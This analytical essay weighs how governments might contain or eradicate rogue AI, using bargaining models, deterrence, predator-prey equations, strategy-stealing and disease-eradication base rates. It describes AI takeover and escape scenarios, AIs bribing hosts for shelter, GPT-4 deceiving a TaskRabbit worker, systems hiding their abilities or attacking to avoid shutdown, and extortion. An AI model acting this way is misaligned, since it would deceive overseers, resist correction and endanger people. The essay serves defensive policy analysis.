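An AI that can plan could look for the weakest link and make it weaker. Suppose it offers the last country 20 to leave its data centres alone. The rest of the world must now pay that country more than 24 instead of 4, which it can still afford. But if 20 countries are in the same position, the AI has to pay only one of them, while the rest of the world must outbid it in all 20. That would cost more than 480, over twice what the rest of the world would gain.

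The AI might get shelter for much less than 20. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) shows that when several identical groups can supply what an AI needs, they bid the price down until each gets no more than it would without a deal. Governments could respond by threatening sanctions, which costs little if the threats work. Unlike subsidies, sanctions do not have to be paid for in every country that might be tempted, but governments would have to find out who is sheltering the AI.

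The weakest link could be a person or a company rather than a country. If one person in a million were willing to keep a model file on a private disk, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide. Running a strong model takes much more equipment than storing it, so a running copy would need a richer or less careful host, such as a company that rents out servers without asking who its customers are.

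Human allies are also a risk to the AI, because they can change sides. A landlord who suspects a tenant's computers are running a rogue AI can call the police, and a reward larger than the AI's payments would give the landlord a reason to do so. Promising not to prosecute people who come forward would also help, since some may not have known at first whom they were working for.

### What AI persuasion has achieved

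Researchers have documented AI systems deceiving people, but mostly for small favours or in games. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, describe a safety test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to pass a check meant to confirm that it was human. When the worker asked why it needed help, GPT-4 pretended to be blind. They also cite CICERO, a system that plays the strategy game Diplomacy better than the average person, partly by forming alliances with human players and then breaking them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that agents bargained in bad faith in simulated trading.

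Nobody in these cases knowingly sheltered an AI that the authorities were hunting. The agent that used invented identities in AISI's test made the nearest attempt at sustained pressure on a real person, and it failed. It is therefore conjecture that an AI could win the loyalty of an official, a political movement or a government. It is much less speculative that an AI with money could hire people, because hiring strangers online takes little persuasion and they may never learn who their employer is.

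Gruetzemacher suggests closing the routes that software can reliably exploit, for instance by giving power stations a physical shutdown that no program can bypass. A rogue AI would then have to depend on less certain methods, such as manipulating people. This would help defenders, but it would also make the staff who operate the shutdown more valuable targets.

### The price of peace

Suppose a rogue AI has a 5 percent chance of winning something it values at 100, and gets nothing if it fails. Fighting is then worth 5 to it on average, so it should prefer any credible offer worth more than 5. The conclusion depends on five premises:

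1. The AI judges a gamble by its average value. If it disliked risk it would settle for less than 5, and if it liked risk it would demand more.
2. Partial success is worth something to it. An AI that values only complete control would reject everything else.
3. It estimates its chances correctly. If it wrongly believed it had a 30 percent chance, it would turn down an offer of 20.
4. It believes the offer. If it thinks people are only 50 percent likely to keep their word, the offer must be worth more than 10.
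5. By accepting, it gives up the chance to fight. Otherwise it could take the payment and still attack later.

People could also gain from such a deal. Suppose the 100 is a stock of computing power that both sides want. If they fight, the AI gets 5 on average and people keep 95, but emergency measures use up 10 of that, which leaves people with 85. Any agreement that gives the AI more than 5 and less than 15 is better for both sides than a fight.

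Species coexist in many ways, but never on agreed terms. A parasite may become milder over many generations, but it cannot promise to stay in one host in exchange for being left alone. An AI that can plan might make such a bargain, so a forecast that allows only for containment, elimination or human defeat leaves out negotiated coexistence. The forecast also needs a rule for counting AI copies that run under an agreement. If people have authorised the copies and can enforce the terms, the copies are arguably no longer rogue, so a territory could count as having eliminated rogue AI partly through an agreement.

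### Announcing eradication

Announcing a goal can change what a planner does. Suppose a hidden AI could attack now with a 5 percent chance of success, or wait two years and have a 20 percent chance. If nobody is looking for it, it will wait. Now suppose a search has a 90 percent chance of finding it within those two years. If the AI knows about the search, waiting gives it only a 2 percent chance of success, so it does better to attack at once.

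| Policy | What the AI does | Chance that it wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | Waits two years | 20 percent |
| Announced search | Attacks now | 5 percent |
| Secret search | Waits, unaware of the search | 2 percent |

The announcement brings the attack forward, but people are still safer than if they had not searched, because the AI would otherwise have attacked later with a better chance of succeeding. The advantage would be smaller if even a failed attack did enormous damage, since the AI attacks in both cases. The secret search is safest in this example, though a government could hardly search the world's data centres without anyone noticing.

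Pressure also reduces how much defenders must offer the AI to reach a deal. Without a search, the AI expects 20 from waiting, so an offer would have to be worth more than that to it. Once a search is announced, an offer worth slightly more than 5 is enough. Defenders who announce a campaign might therefore do well to announce terms of surrender at the same time, if they are prepared to honour them.

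### Promises that are hard to keep

The simplest objection to any deal is that neither side can easily guarantee that it will keep its promises. A new government could cancel its predecessor's commitments, and an AI that is growing stronger may later want better terms. Suppose people offer an AI 1 a year for ten years, and it starts with a 5 percent chance of winning 100 by force. The deal is worth 10 and an attack is worth 5 on average, so the AI accepts. If its chance of winning has risen to 15 percent after five years, an attack is worth 15 and the remaining payments only 5, so it does better to attack.

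*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls a similar pattern "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust and defects when the stakes are highest. People could hold back most of the money until the end, but the AI would then have to trust them for longer.

People and AIs can both use commitment devices. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes soft devices, which make breaking a promise less attractive, from hard ones, which make it impossible. People could place money with an independent trustee who pays the AI as long as it complies. An AI could surrender passwords it would need for an attack, although it might have kept others.

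Hidden copies make compliance hard to check. If an AI promises to hand over 100 copies and hands over 90, defenders may be unable to tell that ten are missing. They could more easily check a promise about large data centres because they can inspect them. Other copies may also disregard a promise made by one copy. Salib and Goldstein suggest treating copies as one decision-maker if they have identical goals and can coordinate, but defenders might not know whether either condition holds.

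Offers can also encourage false claims. An AI with a 1 percent chance of winning could claim to have a 5 percent chance. If people paid each copy separately, it would also have a reason to make more copies. A strong AI may also pretend to be weak. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any highly capable AI they recognised, such systems would hide their abilities whenever they expected to gain more than they lost by hiding. This applies to aligned systems too if they value continuing to run, so concealment alone would not prove that an AI was misaligned.

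*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that the ability to make binding promises also makes extortion easier. An AI that could prove it would honour a deal might equally prove that it would wipe a hospital's records unless the hospital paid.

One proposed defence against threats is to give a negotiating agent a surrogate goal, a second, harmless goal that it cares about as much as its real one. A hospital could design its agent to be as reluctant to lose a worthless file as its records, but slightly less willing to give in to threats against the records than to threats against the file. An extortionist would then do better to threaten the file, and the hospital would lose little if the threat were carried out. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) stresses that the extortionist must believe the agent has this goal. A rogue AI could also bypass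 the agent and threaten the hospital's director, who cannot simply adopt a new goal.

### Trade and legal standing

Salib and Goldstein argue that the law could help people and AI systems escape a conflict neither wants. They start with a game in which people and a misaligned AI each decide whether to attack. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
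|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People do not attack | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side in this prisoner's dilemma does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither did. A law against deleting AI systems might not solve this, because people might still exploit the AI. They would have to leave it more than 1,000 to keep it obedient, and they would prefer this to peace only if they kept more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met if a one-sided victory yields 5,000 to share, but not if it yields 3,999.

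Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be useless, because the victim of a breach would not be left to sue. But courts could enforce many small contracts, such as computing power in exchange for medical research, and each would make peace more valuable. If trade brought each side 500 a year for five years, peace would be worth 5,500 to each, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. A side that expected to be attacked would still do better to attack, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

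The proposal applies to a rogue AI only if it comes forward, since a court cannot enforce a contract against a party it cannot find. Salib and Goldstein also limit the argument to systems of roughly human ability, because people can switch off much weaker systems and much stronger ones may need nothing from people. A related proposal is to make deals with early misaligned systems while they are still weak enough to accept modest terms. Mohseni likewise thinks binding commitments are most likely to work if people set them up before losing their leverage.

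Mohseni's model shows how trade could stop protecting people. Suppose people need 40 percent of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and this share is also enough to keep them working. An AI that does not care about them but would lose 50 percent of its output without them is better off leaving them the 40 percent. Once it would lose only 30 percent, it is better off keeping those resources. If people could also destroy 15 percent of its output in a conflict, its total loss would be 45 percent and a deal would again be possible. But if its potential output then doubled and the damage people could do stayed the same, that 15 percent would fall to 7.5, and the total of 37.5 percent would be too low for a deal.

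Others expect misaligned AI to cooperate with people often, or to avoid them. People could exterminate many more species than they try to, but most species are useful to them, not worth the trouble or too insignificant to notice. Greater ability makes it easier to avoid a conflict as well as to win one, so it does not by itself make an attack more likely. Mohseni cites a similar argument by Matthew Barnett, that an AI that doesn't need humans also has less reason to harm them.

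This is a good reason not to assume that every misaligned AI would attack. But counting only the species that coexist today overstates how safe weaker species are, because it leaves out those that stronger species have already wiped out. An AI could also harm people without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy. Horses and mules declined in the United States without anyone having to be hostile to them. Mohseni notes that the country lost most of them after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

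### When deterrence works

Gruetzemacher argues that visible resilience can deter an AI from trying to seize control. If a country has food reserves, backup power and a government that can function during a shutdown, its leaders are more likely to order drastic containment. An AI that knows this should consider a takeover less likely to succeed.

Suppose an AI would succeed 50 percent of the time without drastic containment and 5 percent of the time with it. If leaders fear the side effects so much that they have only a 20 percent chance of ordering containment, the AI's chance of success is 41 percent. If good preparation raises the chance that they order it to 90 percent, the AI's chance falls to 9.5 percent. An AI that values victory at 100 and its present situation at 15 would attack in the first case but not in the second.

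But an AI that expects people to delete it soon has nothing to lose, so it would attack with a 9.5 percent chance of success, or even 1 percent. Gruetzemacher accepts that systems facing replacement may take large risks, and Salib and Goldstein make the same point about legal penalties, which cannot leave such an AI worse off than it already expects to be. Deterrence therefore works better if the AI has something to lose, such as property or permission to keep running. Resilience also reduces what people would have to offer, because an AI with a 9.5 percent chance of success should accept much less than one with a 41 percent chance.

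Deterrence can also fail if an AI overestimates its chances of success or doubts that governments would cut the power to millions of people. Nor can deterrence prevent an accident in which several systems cause harm that none of them intended. Resilience still helps in these cases, because food reserves and backup power reduce the damage whether or not an AI has taken them into account.

Defenders have to let an AI see some of their preparations if they want to deter it, but they may need to keep their methods for catching it secret. They can publicise measures that work even when an adversary knows about them, such as food stores and manual shutdown switches, and say much less about how they detect hidden copies.

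## Aligned AI as an immune system or natural enemy

Besides defenses that don't depend on AI, such as food stores and manual switches, people will have aligned AI systems that could search for rogue copies, repair weaknesses and respond within seconds. An immune system often clears an infection completely, which suggests that these defenders might eliminate rogue AI. A natural enemy released against a pest usually leaves some of the pest alive, which suggests they might only contain it. Both analogies rest on premises that may not hold for AI.

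### Self and non-self

An immune system has to attack germs it has never met without attacking the body. T cells, a type of white blood cell, carry receptors that vary at random. Before they enter the bloodstream, an organ called the thymus exposes them to the body's own proteins, and most of those that react strongly die. The surviving cells react mainly to foreign molecules, so the body can detect new germs by screening its T cells against a sample of its own proteins, without needing a list of germs.

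Nouri's proposed "digital immune system" would also detect threats by comparing them with a sample of what is normal. That method works against most germs because their molecules differ from ours, but a rogue copy of an AI can be identical to an authorised one, so there may be nothing foreign to detect.

Unlike the body, network owners can keep a register of what may run and set their machines to refuse any program without the owner's cryptographic signature. A rogue copy would fail this check even if it were identical to an authorised copy, because the machines check for permission, not appearance. To get around the check, the copy would have to steal the signing key, take over an authorised copy or persuade someone to sign for it. A data centre could work this way, but many people would object if their own laptops ran only approved programs.

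Immune systems also attack the body by mistake. In type 1 diabetes they destroy the cells that make insulin, and in sepsis an extreme response to an infection damages the patient's organs. Aligned AI with the authority to switch off machines could do comparable harm.

Gruetzemacher would therefore use circuit breakers for accidental chain reactions between AI systems, but he prefers measures that people authorise step by step when facing a deliberate adversary. Circuit breakers act automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices plunge. He thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for shutting down power or production, because a false alarm would do so much damage.

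Automatic responses are also risky because an adversary that can plan could trigger them deliberately. A rogue AI that knew what made a hospital disconnect its network could cause a disconnection without breaking in. But waiting for human approval is dangerous too if copies of the AI double every 53 minutes. Defenders could automate small steps that they can quickly reverse, such as isolating one machine, and let people decide whether to cut the power.

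### Patches and immune memory

After an infection, some immune cells survive for years and respond faster if the same pathogen returns. This memory can fade, and each person has to acquire it separately. Protection from some whooping cough vaccines, for example, fades within several years. A software repair does not fade, and the same repair works on every machine that runs the program.

Aligned AI can also produce repairs quickly. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla, Firefox's developer, rated as high-severity. Mozilla then sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users, faster than any vaccination campaign could protect that many people. In April 2026, after it gained access to the stronger Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's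 *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* (2026).

But an attacker can learn where a flaw was by studying the patch, which a virus cannot do with a vaccine. The attacker compares the program before and after the repair, works out what changed and attacks machines that have not yet installed the patch. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, the model built working exploits from 8 of them. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, each of which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

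Open-weight models can do this too. Some Firefox fixes become public before users receive the update, and GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models*. A public fix therefore protects the machines that have it but puts the others in more danger until they update. *A year to fix security*, a software developer's 2026 essay, argues that finding and fixing flaws has become fast, and that the hard part is now getting the fixes onto people's machines.

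The comparison with immune memory therefore understates how well a patch can work and leaves out the danger a patch creates. Developers can reduce that danger by keeping a fix private until the update is ready and installing it automatically, but they can do less for old devices that never receive updates.

### Natural enemies and the Lotka–Volterra equilibrium

In the late 1880s, California's citrus growers imported an Australian ladybird, the vedalia beetle, to eat the cottony cushion scale, an insect that was ruining their groves. The beetle brought the scale under control within about two years. Both species still live there, but ecologists regard this as a typical success for a natural enemy.

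Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently worked out a simple explanation in the 1920s. Let *x* be the number of pests and *y* the number of predators:

change in pests per week = *ax* − *bxy*

change in predators per week = *cxy* − *dy*

Here *a* is the pests' growth rate without predators, and *b* is the share of the pests that one predator eats in a week. Predators die at rate *d* and breed at rate *c* for each pest. Both populations hold steady when *y* = *a*/*b* and *x* = *d*/*c*.

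For example, suppose pests grow by 10 percent a week and each predator eats 0.1 percent of them a week. Predators die at 5 percent a week, and each pest raises their weekly breeding rate by 0.01 percentage points. The steady state is 500 pests and 100 predators. If the pests fall to 250, the predators breed at only 2.5 percent a week while still dying at 5 percent, so their numbers drop and the pests recover. In the equations, both populations usually keep cycling around the steady state without settling there. The pests never reach zero, though a real population might die out by chance at the bottom of a cycle.

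If the pests' growth rate in the model doubles to 20 percent, the steady state has 200 predators but still 500 pests, because the additional predators eat the additional pests. A poison that kills an extra 2 percent of both species each week raises the number of pests to 700 and lowers the number of predators to 80. Citrus growers saw something like this in the 1940s, when DDT killed the vedalia beetles and the scale insect returned.

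Applied to rogue AI, the model would predict that defenders contain the copies but never eliminate them. The long-run number of copies would depend on how readily defenders multiplied when there were copies to find, and faster copying would not raise that number. This would be reassuring if 500 copies could do little harm.

### Defenders who do not starve

The prediction depends on predators starving when pests are scarce. Aligned defenders do not need rogue AI to survive, so they can keep searching after it becomes rare. Suppose there are always 120 defending teams, each as effective as one predator in the example. Together they remove 12 percent of copies a week while replication adds 10 percent, so the population shrinks by 2 percent a week and would fall from 500 to less than one in about six years. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes each team removes the same share of copies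 however few remain.

Brown tree snakes reached Guam in the mid-twentieth century and wiped out most of its native forest birds. They could do this partly because they also ate lizards and rodents, which kept them numerous after the birds became rare. Similarly, a security team that also deals with fraud and ordinary hacking would have work, and a budget, in years when it found no rogue AI.

A team that works only on rogue AI could still lose its funding. If a government started with 120 such teams and cut the number by 5 percent for every week without an incident, after four weeks it would have fewer than the 100 needed to stop growth. Funding would then fall when incidents became rare, much as the predators in the equations decline when prey is scarce. Rogue copies could exploit this by stopping their attacks until a budget review was over, whereas an insect cannot decide to stop eating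 oranges until the ladybirds have starved. Governments could avoid this by fixing the funding for several years, or by paying for searches completed instead of copies found.

Unlike predators, human defenders also own the pest's habitat, which includes data centres, chip factories and power stations. An electricity company, for example, can cut off power to a data centre.

Zhou and Freeman's experiments suggest that cheap devices in people's homes weaken this advantage, because no single owner controls them. People could also lose it gradually. Gruetzemacher uses the term "slow capture" for institutions coming to depend on AI so heavily, and losing so many of their own skills, that they can no longer control it in practice. Such institutions might not dare to switch off the power station, even though they would still own it.

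### The strategy-stealing assumption

The advantage in resources supports a more general argument that aligned AI would win or at least hold its own. The argument is called strategy-stealing, after a proof in game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra move can never hurt a player. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have a winning strategy.

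In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) applies a similar idea to AI. He imagines that unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people with aligned AI control the rest. He divides these people into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI. If the unaligned AI has a good strategy for gaining influence, each group can use one just as good. By symmetry, the unaligned AI and each group should end up with about 1 percent of the influence, so people keep about 99 percent.

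The conclusion is only that the unaligned AI does not gain on everyone else. It keeps its 1 percent, so even a sound version of the argument supports containment more directly than elimination. To remove the AI, the 99 groups would have to act together against it.

The argument requires that the defenders' AI be about as capable as the rogue AI, and that people control most of the resources and be free to use them. For every strategy a rogue AI could use, including attack, people must have an equally good one. One side's gains must be the other side's losses, and the defenders must not waste their advantage fighting one another.

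Under Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, the defenders' AI has to think of the rogue AI's strategy, or a good answer to it, beforehand. People don't need to copy the rogue AI's moves one by one, which may be impossible after a surprise attack. They also don't need to know exactly what they want in the distant future. An aligned AI could gather what Christiano calls flexible influence, meaning money, computing power and other resources that people can later use for whatever they decide.

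### How far ahead are the defenders?

People currently do better than the argument's first premise requires, at least against rogue AI built from open-weight models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that these models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber ability. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put the gap between open-weight and frontier models at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On simulated company networks, which require many steps, it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

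Opus 4.5 had a 16 percent success rate in Palisade's replication tests, and Opus 4.6, released three months later, had an 81 percent success rate. Defenders with the newer model could look for flaws that the older one would probably miss, and repair them before attackers had anything as good.

Whether companies finish in time depends mostly on how long installation takes. If they need one month to find and fix a flaw and three more to install the fix on 90 percent of a million machines, a six-month lead leaves them two months to spare, and a four-month lead is just enough. With either lead, 100,000 machines remain vulnerable. The timetable also assumes that attackers do not learn about the flaw from the fix, although they did in Epoch AI's tests.

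The lead delays attackers, and defenders can use some of that time to build lasting protection, but it does not stop attackers from reaching today's level of ability later. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States and Britain, that powerful hacking abilities can no longer be limited to benign users.

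A weaker attacker can also make more attempts if each is cheaper. AISI calculates that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help with a step that the model completes occasionally, but not with one it can never complete.

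The six-month figure compares types of model and doesn't cover a closed model that escapes. If a company's best system went rogue, the defenders might have no lead and would have to rely on having more computing power and more copies. Some defenders also don't have the best model. A small hospital may use security software that is several years old, so it could be behind an attacker.

### Where copying a strategy fails

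Attack can be easier than defence. Suppose there are 1,000 sites. Each takes one unit of resources to protect, and an attacker can destroy an unprotected site with one unit. If the defenders have 990 units and the attacker has 10, the defenders hold 99 percent of the resources, but ten sites are unprotected and the attacker has just enough to destroy them all. Copying the attack would not help the defenders, because they want the sites to stay standing.

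In *Michael Thiessen's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, Thiessen gives the example of an AI that guards a house. It cannot simply wait for attacks, because an attacker could cut off the power or destroy the AI's processor with a laser. To be sure of protecting the house, the AI would have to watch and control a much larger part of the world.

Defenders do better when one piece of work protects many sites. In the example, if it takes 50 units to develop a patch and install it at all 1,000 sites, the defenders can close the flaw and still have 940 units left. So the premise may hold for software flaws that patches can fix but fail for weapons that destroy things faster than anyone can protect them.

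It can also fail because people have more to lose. Suppose two sides of equal ability each have a 50 percent chance of winning a peaceful contest. Either side could instead launch a reckless attack that has a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of ruining everything. An AI that cares only about winning prefers the attack. People might value their own victory at 100, life under the AI's victory at 40 and ruin at 0. They could copy the AI's strategy, but they would be worse off doing so, because the attack is worth only 60 to them on average and the peaceful contest is worth 70.

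Defenders also accept limits that a rogue AI would not face. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a forum essay, points out that the people who control an aligned AI must obey the law and may be liable for what it does. A defensive AI might find a rogue copy on a stranger's computer and have no right to touch it.

Hugging Face met a similar problem when it investigated the July 2026 attack. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that safeguards prevented the leading American models from helping, so the company used GLM-5.2. The American models' lead of several months was therefore of little use. Developers could solve this problem by arranging access for trusted defenders in advance. The legal limits are harder to relax because they also protect people from defenders' mistakes.

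Finally, the 99 groups may not act together. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, another forum essay, considers a world in which many people control artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The essay argues that even if every system obeyed its owner, the first owner to attack would probably win, so each would have a reason to strike first. Aligned AI in the wrong hands would then be as dangerous as rogue AI.

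Disagreement over policy could slow defenders too. In early 2025 RAND asked 24 American experts about 11 kinds of legal and policy measures to prevent AI catastrophes. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports that the experts had limited optimism that most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and became more sceptical over three rounds of questions. The incidents of 2026 may have changed some of their minds, but a single rogue population would still face defenders with different governments, laws and interests.

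### Measures people may refuse

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that defence against out-of-control AI may require measures that people will not accept. These demands can grow, as in Thiessen's guarded house, where a guard that must control the power supply, the neighbours' equipment and anything that could carry a laser has a good deal of authority over people who have done nothing wrong. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* similarly predicts that stopping others from developing dangerous AI at all will be "risky or bloody" unless AI improves very suddenly.

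Whether defenders can safely contain rogue AI at a low level, without eradicating it, depends on how much damage a small rogue population could do. If one copy on a private computer could cause a catastrophe, defenders would need to find every copy and keep watching everyone who could start another, which might mean inspecting private computers all over the world. If a catastrophe required thousands of copies and several large data centres, defenders could watch the data centres and leave most people alone.

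Many useful defences also require very little from the public. Few people object when their browser updates itself, and a limit on transfers from new bank accounts affects few customers. Byrnes's argument is strongest where such measures are not enough. Even then, people might accept measures after a disaster that they had refused before it, although an adversary that can plan would have strong reason to avoid causing a small disaster that served as a warning.

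### RAND's last resorts

If rogue AI had already spread around the world, governments might consider much more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses several with potentially global reach that the United States could, at least in theory, use alone and at short notice. Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told Vox that people suggest such "wild options" as if they were viable.

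One is an electromagnetic pulse, the brief, intense field that a nuclear warhead creates when it explodes high above the Earth, which can damage electronics below. At its peak of 50,000 volts per metre, the field would induce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, and data centres may have similar protection. Each explosion would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres with a strong field, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 warheads, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

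For this to work, enough unprotected electronics would have to fail, and the United States would need enough suitable weapons. The pulse would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. Other nuclear powers would also have to believe they were not under attack. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all these conditions would hold, especially globally. A pulse that hurt people's ability to fight back more than it hurt the AI would resemble DDT in the citrus groves, which did more damage to the pest's enemies than to the pest.

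Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but the internet has no single switch. In one of the three approaches Vermeer describes, governments would make the largest network companies stop announcing which addresses they can reach, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States. In another, governments would shut down the 13 root servers that help translate website names into numerical addresses. This is more practical because nine of the 12 organisations that run these servers have their headquarters in the United States. But many computers keep their own records, so names would go on working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

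The third approach is to disconnect the physical equipment. The internet has more than 1,000 exchanges where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain. All three approaches would at best contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove it, and organise the search without the internet.

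Vermeer also considers two kinds of AI tool. Digital vermin would be programs that copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that a rogue AI needs. They would have to break into systems, adapt to new ones and survive the rogue AI's attempts to remove them. Ideally they would also have a kill switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it. This is close to releasing one pest to crowd out another. Farmers in Queensland tried a natural enemy in 1935, releasing cane toads to eat the beetles in their sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles and became a pest themselves.

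A hunter-killer AI would instead search for rogue copies and delete them. It would need to be good at breaking into systems, able to defeat an adaptive opponent, and still under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may conflict, because restrictions that keep the hunter safe could also make it too weak. However, the hunter could use whole data centres openly while the rogue AI had to steal computing power, and this advantage might make up for the restrictions.

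Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other options, but calls them highly speculative. He thinks none of the options is likely to be reliable, so he puts more weight on prevention and on plans that countries agree on before a crisis. Gruetzemacher sees a role for hunter-killers in removing an AI that governments have already contained, because other measures could cut off its power or networks faster. Combining the tools would take care, because an internet shutdown could cut the hunter-killers off from their data centres and the people supervising them.

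### Defences that do not depend on outwitting the AI

Every option so far involves a contest that a more capable AI might win. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest basing safeguards on limits that intelligence cannot remove, such as those set by physics, the mathematics of information and the amount of computation some problems require.

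In the example, two people exchange messages while a superintelligent AI tries to read them. As the AI's assumed abilities grow, the defenders add protection. They take their secret keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals and adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message.

The one-time pad is an example of such a limit. To encrypt a six-letter message, the sender shifts each letter by a random amount that only the sender and recipient know. One possible key would turn the encrypted text into ATTACK, another into DEFEND, and others into every other six-letter word. All the keys were equally likely, so an AI that intercepts the text cannot use it to work out which message was sent, however intelligent the AI is. The method fails if the sender reuses the key, chooses it in a predictable way or lets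 someone steal it. Most other encryption is more convenient but relies on problems that nobody has proved to be hard.

An AI could still persuade a person to give it the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept this but argue that persuasion is uncertain and risks exposure. They recommend requiring several people to jointly approve important actions. If an AI has a 10 percent chance of persuading each of four officials, and their decisions are independent, its chance of persuading all four is 1 in 10,000. The chance would be much higher if the same lie worked on everyone, but the AI would still have to approach four people, any of whom might report it.

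*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the proposal, objects that people have already beaten several of these safeguards. For example, the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, got into computers that were not connected to the internet. The commentary also questions whether anyone could protect all the world's weapons, water supplies, power stations and self-driving cars in time, particularly if AI improves quickly.

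Stuxnet shows that cutting a network cable is not enough if someone can carry in an infected memory stick. But without the cable, the worm could not arrive over the network, and neither could a superintelligent one. A physical limit protects only the route it closes. Similarly, a one-time pad keeps a message secret but does not protect the power station the message is about. Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect each layer of defence to slow the attacker and make detection more likely, but they do not promise that the defence will be perfect.

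The commentary favors giving fewer people access to weapons of mass destruction and vital infrastructure, and having a longer chain of people whom an AI would have to persuade. Governments could not make these changes everywhere at once, but they could start with the few systems where a single failure would do the most harm, such as nuclear weapons and the largest power stations.

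## Past eradications as a guide to forecasts

A government choosing among these defences will want to know how such campaigns usually end. Forecasters often start with a base rate, the share of similar past cases with a given outcome. Nobody has yet fought a self-sustaining population of rogue AI, so the closest cases are campaigns against diseases, pests and old computer worms.

### The record so far

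People have eradicated two diseases. The last natural case of smallpox was in 1977, and officials declared the cattle disease rinderpest gone in 2011.

Polio is close to eradication too, but progress has stalled. Two of its three wild strains are gone, and the third still circulates in Pakistan and Afghanistan. Pakistan cut its annual cases from an estimated 20,000 in the early 1990s to 31 in 2025. By late October 2026, Afghanistan had 42 cases and Pakistan had 6, according to VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026). Pakistan had 12 by 4 December, according to Arab News' *Pakistan confirms 12th polio case of 2026 ahead of nationwide vaccination drive* (2026). That makes at least 54 cases worldwide, compared with 52 in all of 2025.

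Guinea worm, a parasite that people catch from drinking water, affected about 3.5 million people when the Carter Center, a nonprofit, began leading the campaign against it. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) reports ten human cases in 2025. The campaign had no vaccine or drug. Volunteers taught their neighbours to filter water and to report cases, often for rewards of $100 or more (CBS News, *A year after Jimmy Carter's death, the disease he swore to eradicate*).

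But animals carry the worm too. The country figures in El Nuevo Día's *El mundo se acerca a la erradicación del gusano de Guinea humano* (2026) add up to 683 animal infections in 2025, slightly more than the year before. Cameroon had 445 of them and no human cases. In November 2026 Alwihda Info's *Tchad : ver de Guinée au Moyen-Chari* (2026) reported that animal infections were rising again in one province of Chad.

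Clearing a disease from one country is much more common than eradicating it worldwide. By June 2026, 63 countries had eliminated at least one neglected tropical disease, up from 42 at the end of 2020, according to WHO's *Progress against neglected tropical diseases requires sustained action* (2026).

A pest can return decades after it is eliminated. The New World screwworm is a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living animals. The United States eliminated it in 1966 by releasing sterile flies, and the campaign eventually pushed it back to Panama. The fly surged in Panama in 2023 and reached Texas in June 2026. By 29 November, officials had confirmed 191 infestations, according to KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026).

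The success of a pest eradication depends heavily on how far the pest has spread. *Successful Eradication of the Asian Longhorn Beetle, Anoplophora glabripennis, from North-Eastern Italy* (Marchioro and Faccoli, 2021) cites Rejmánek and Pitcairn's analysis of 53 infestations of 18 pest species. The chance of success was about 50 percent for infestations of 0.1 to 1 hectare and about 25 percent for 100 to 1,000 hectares.

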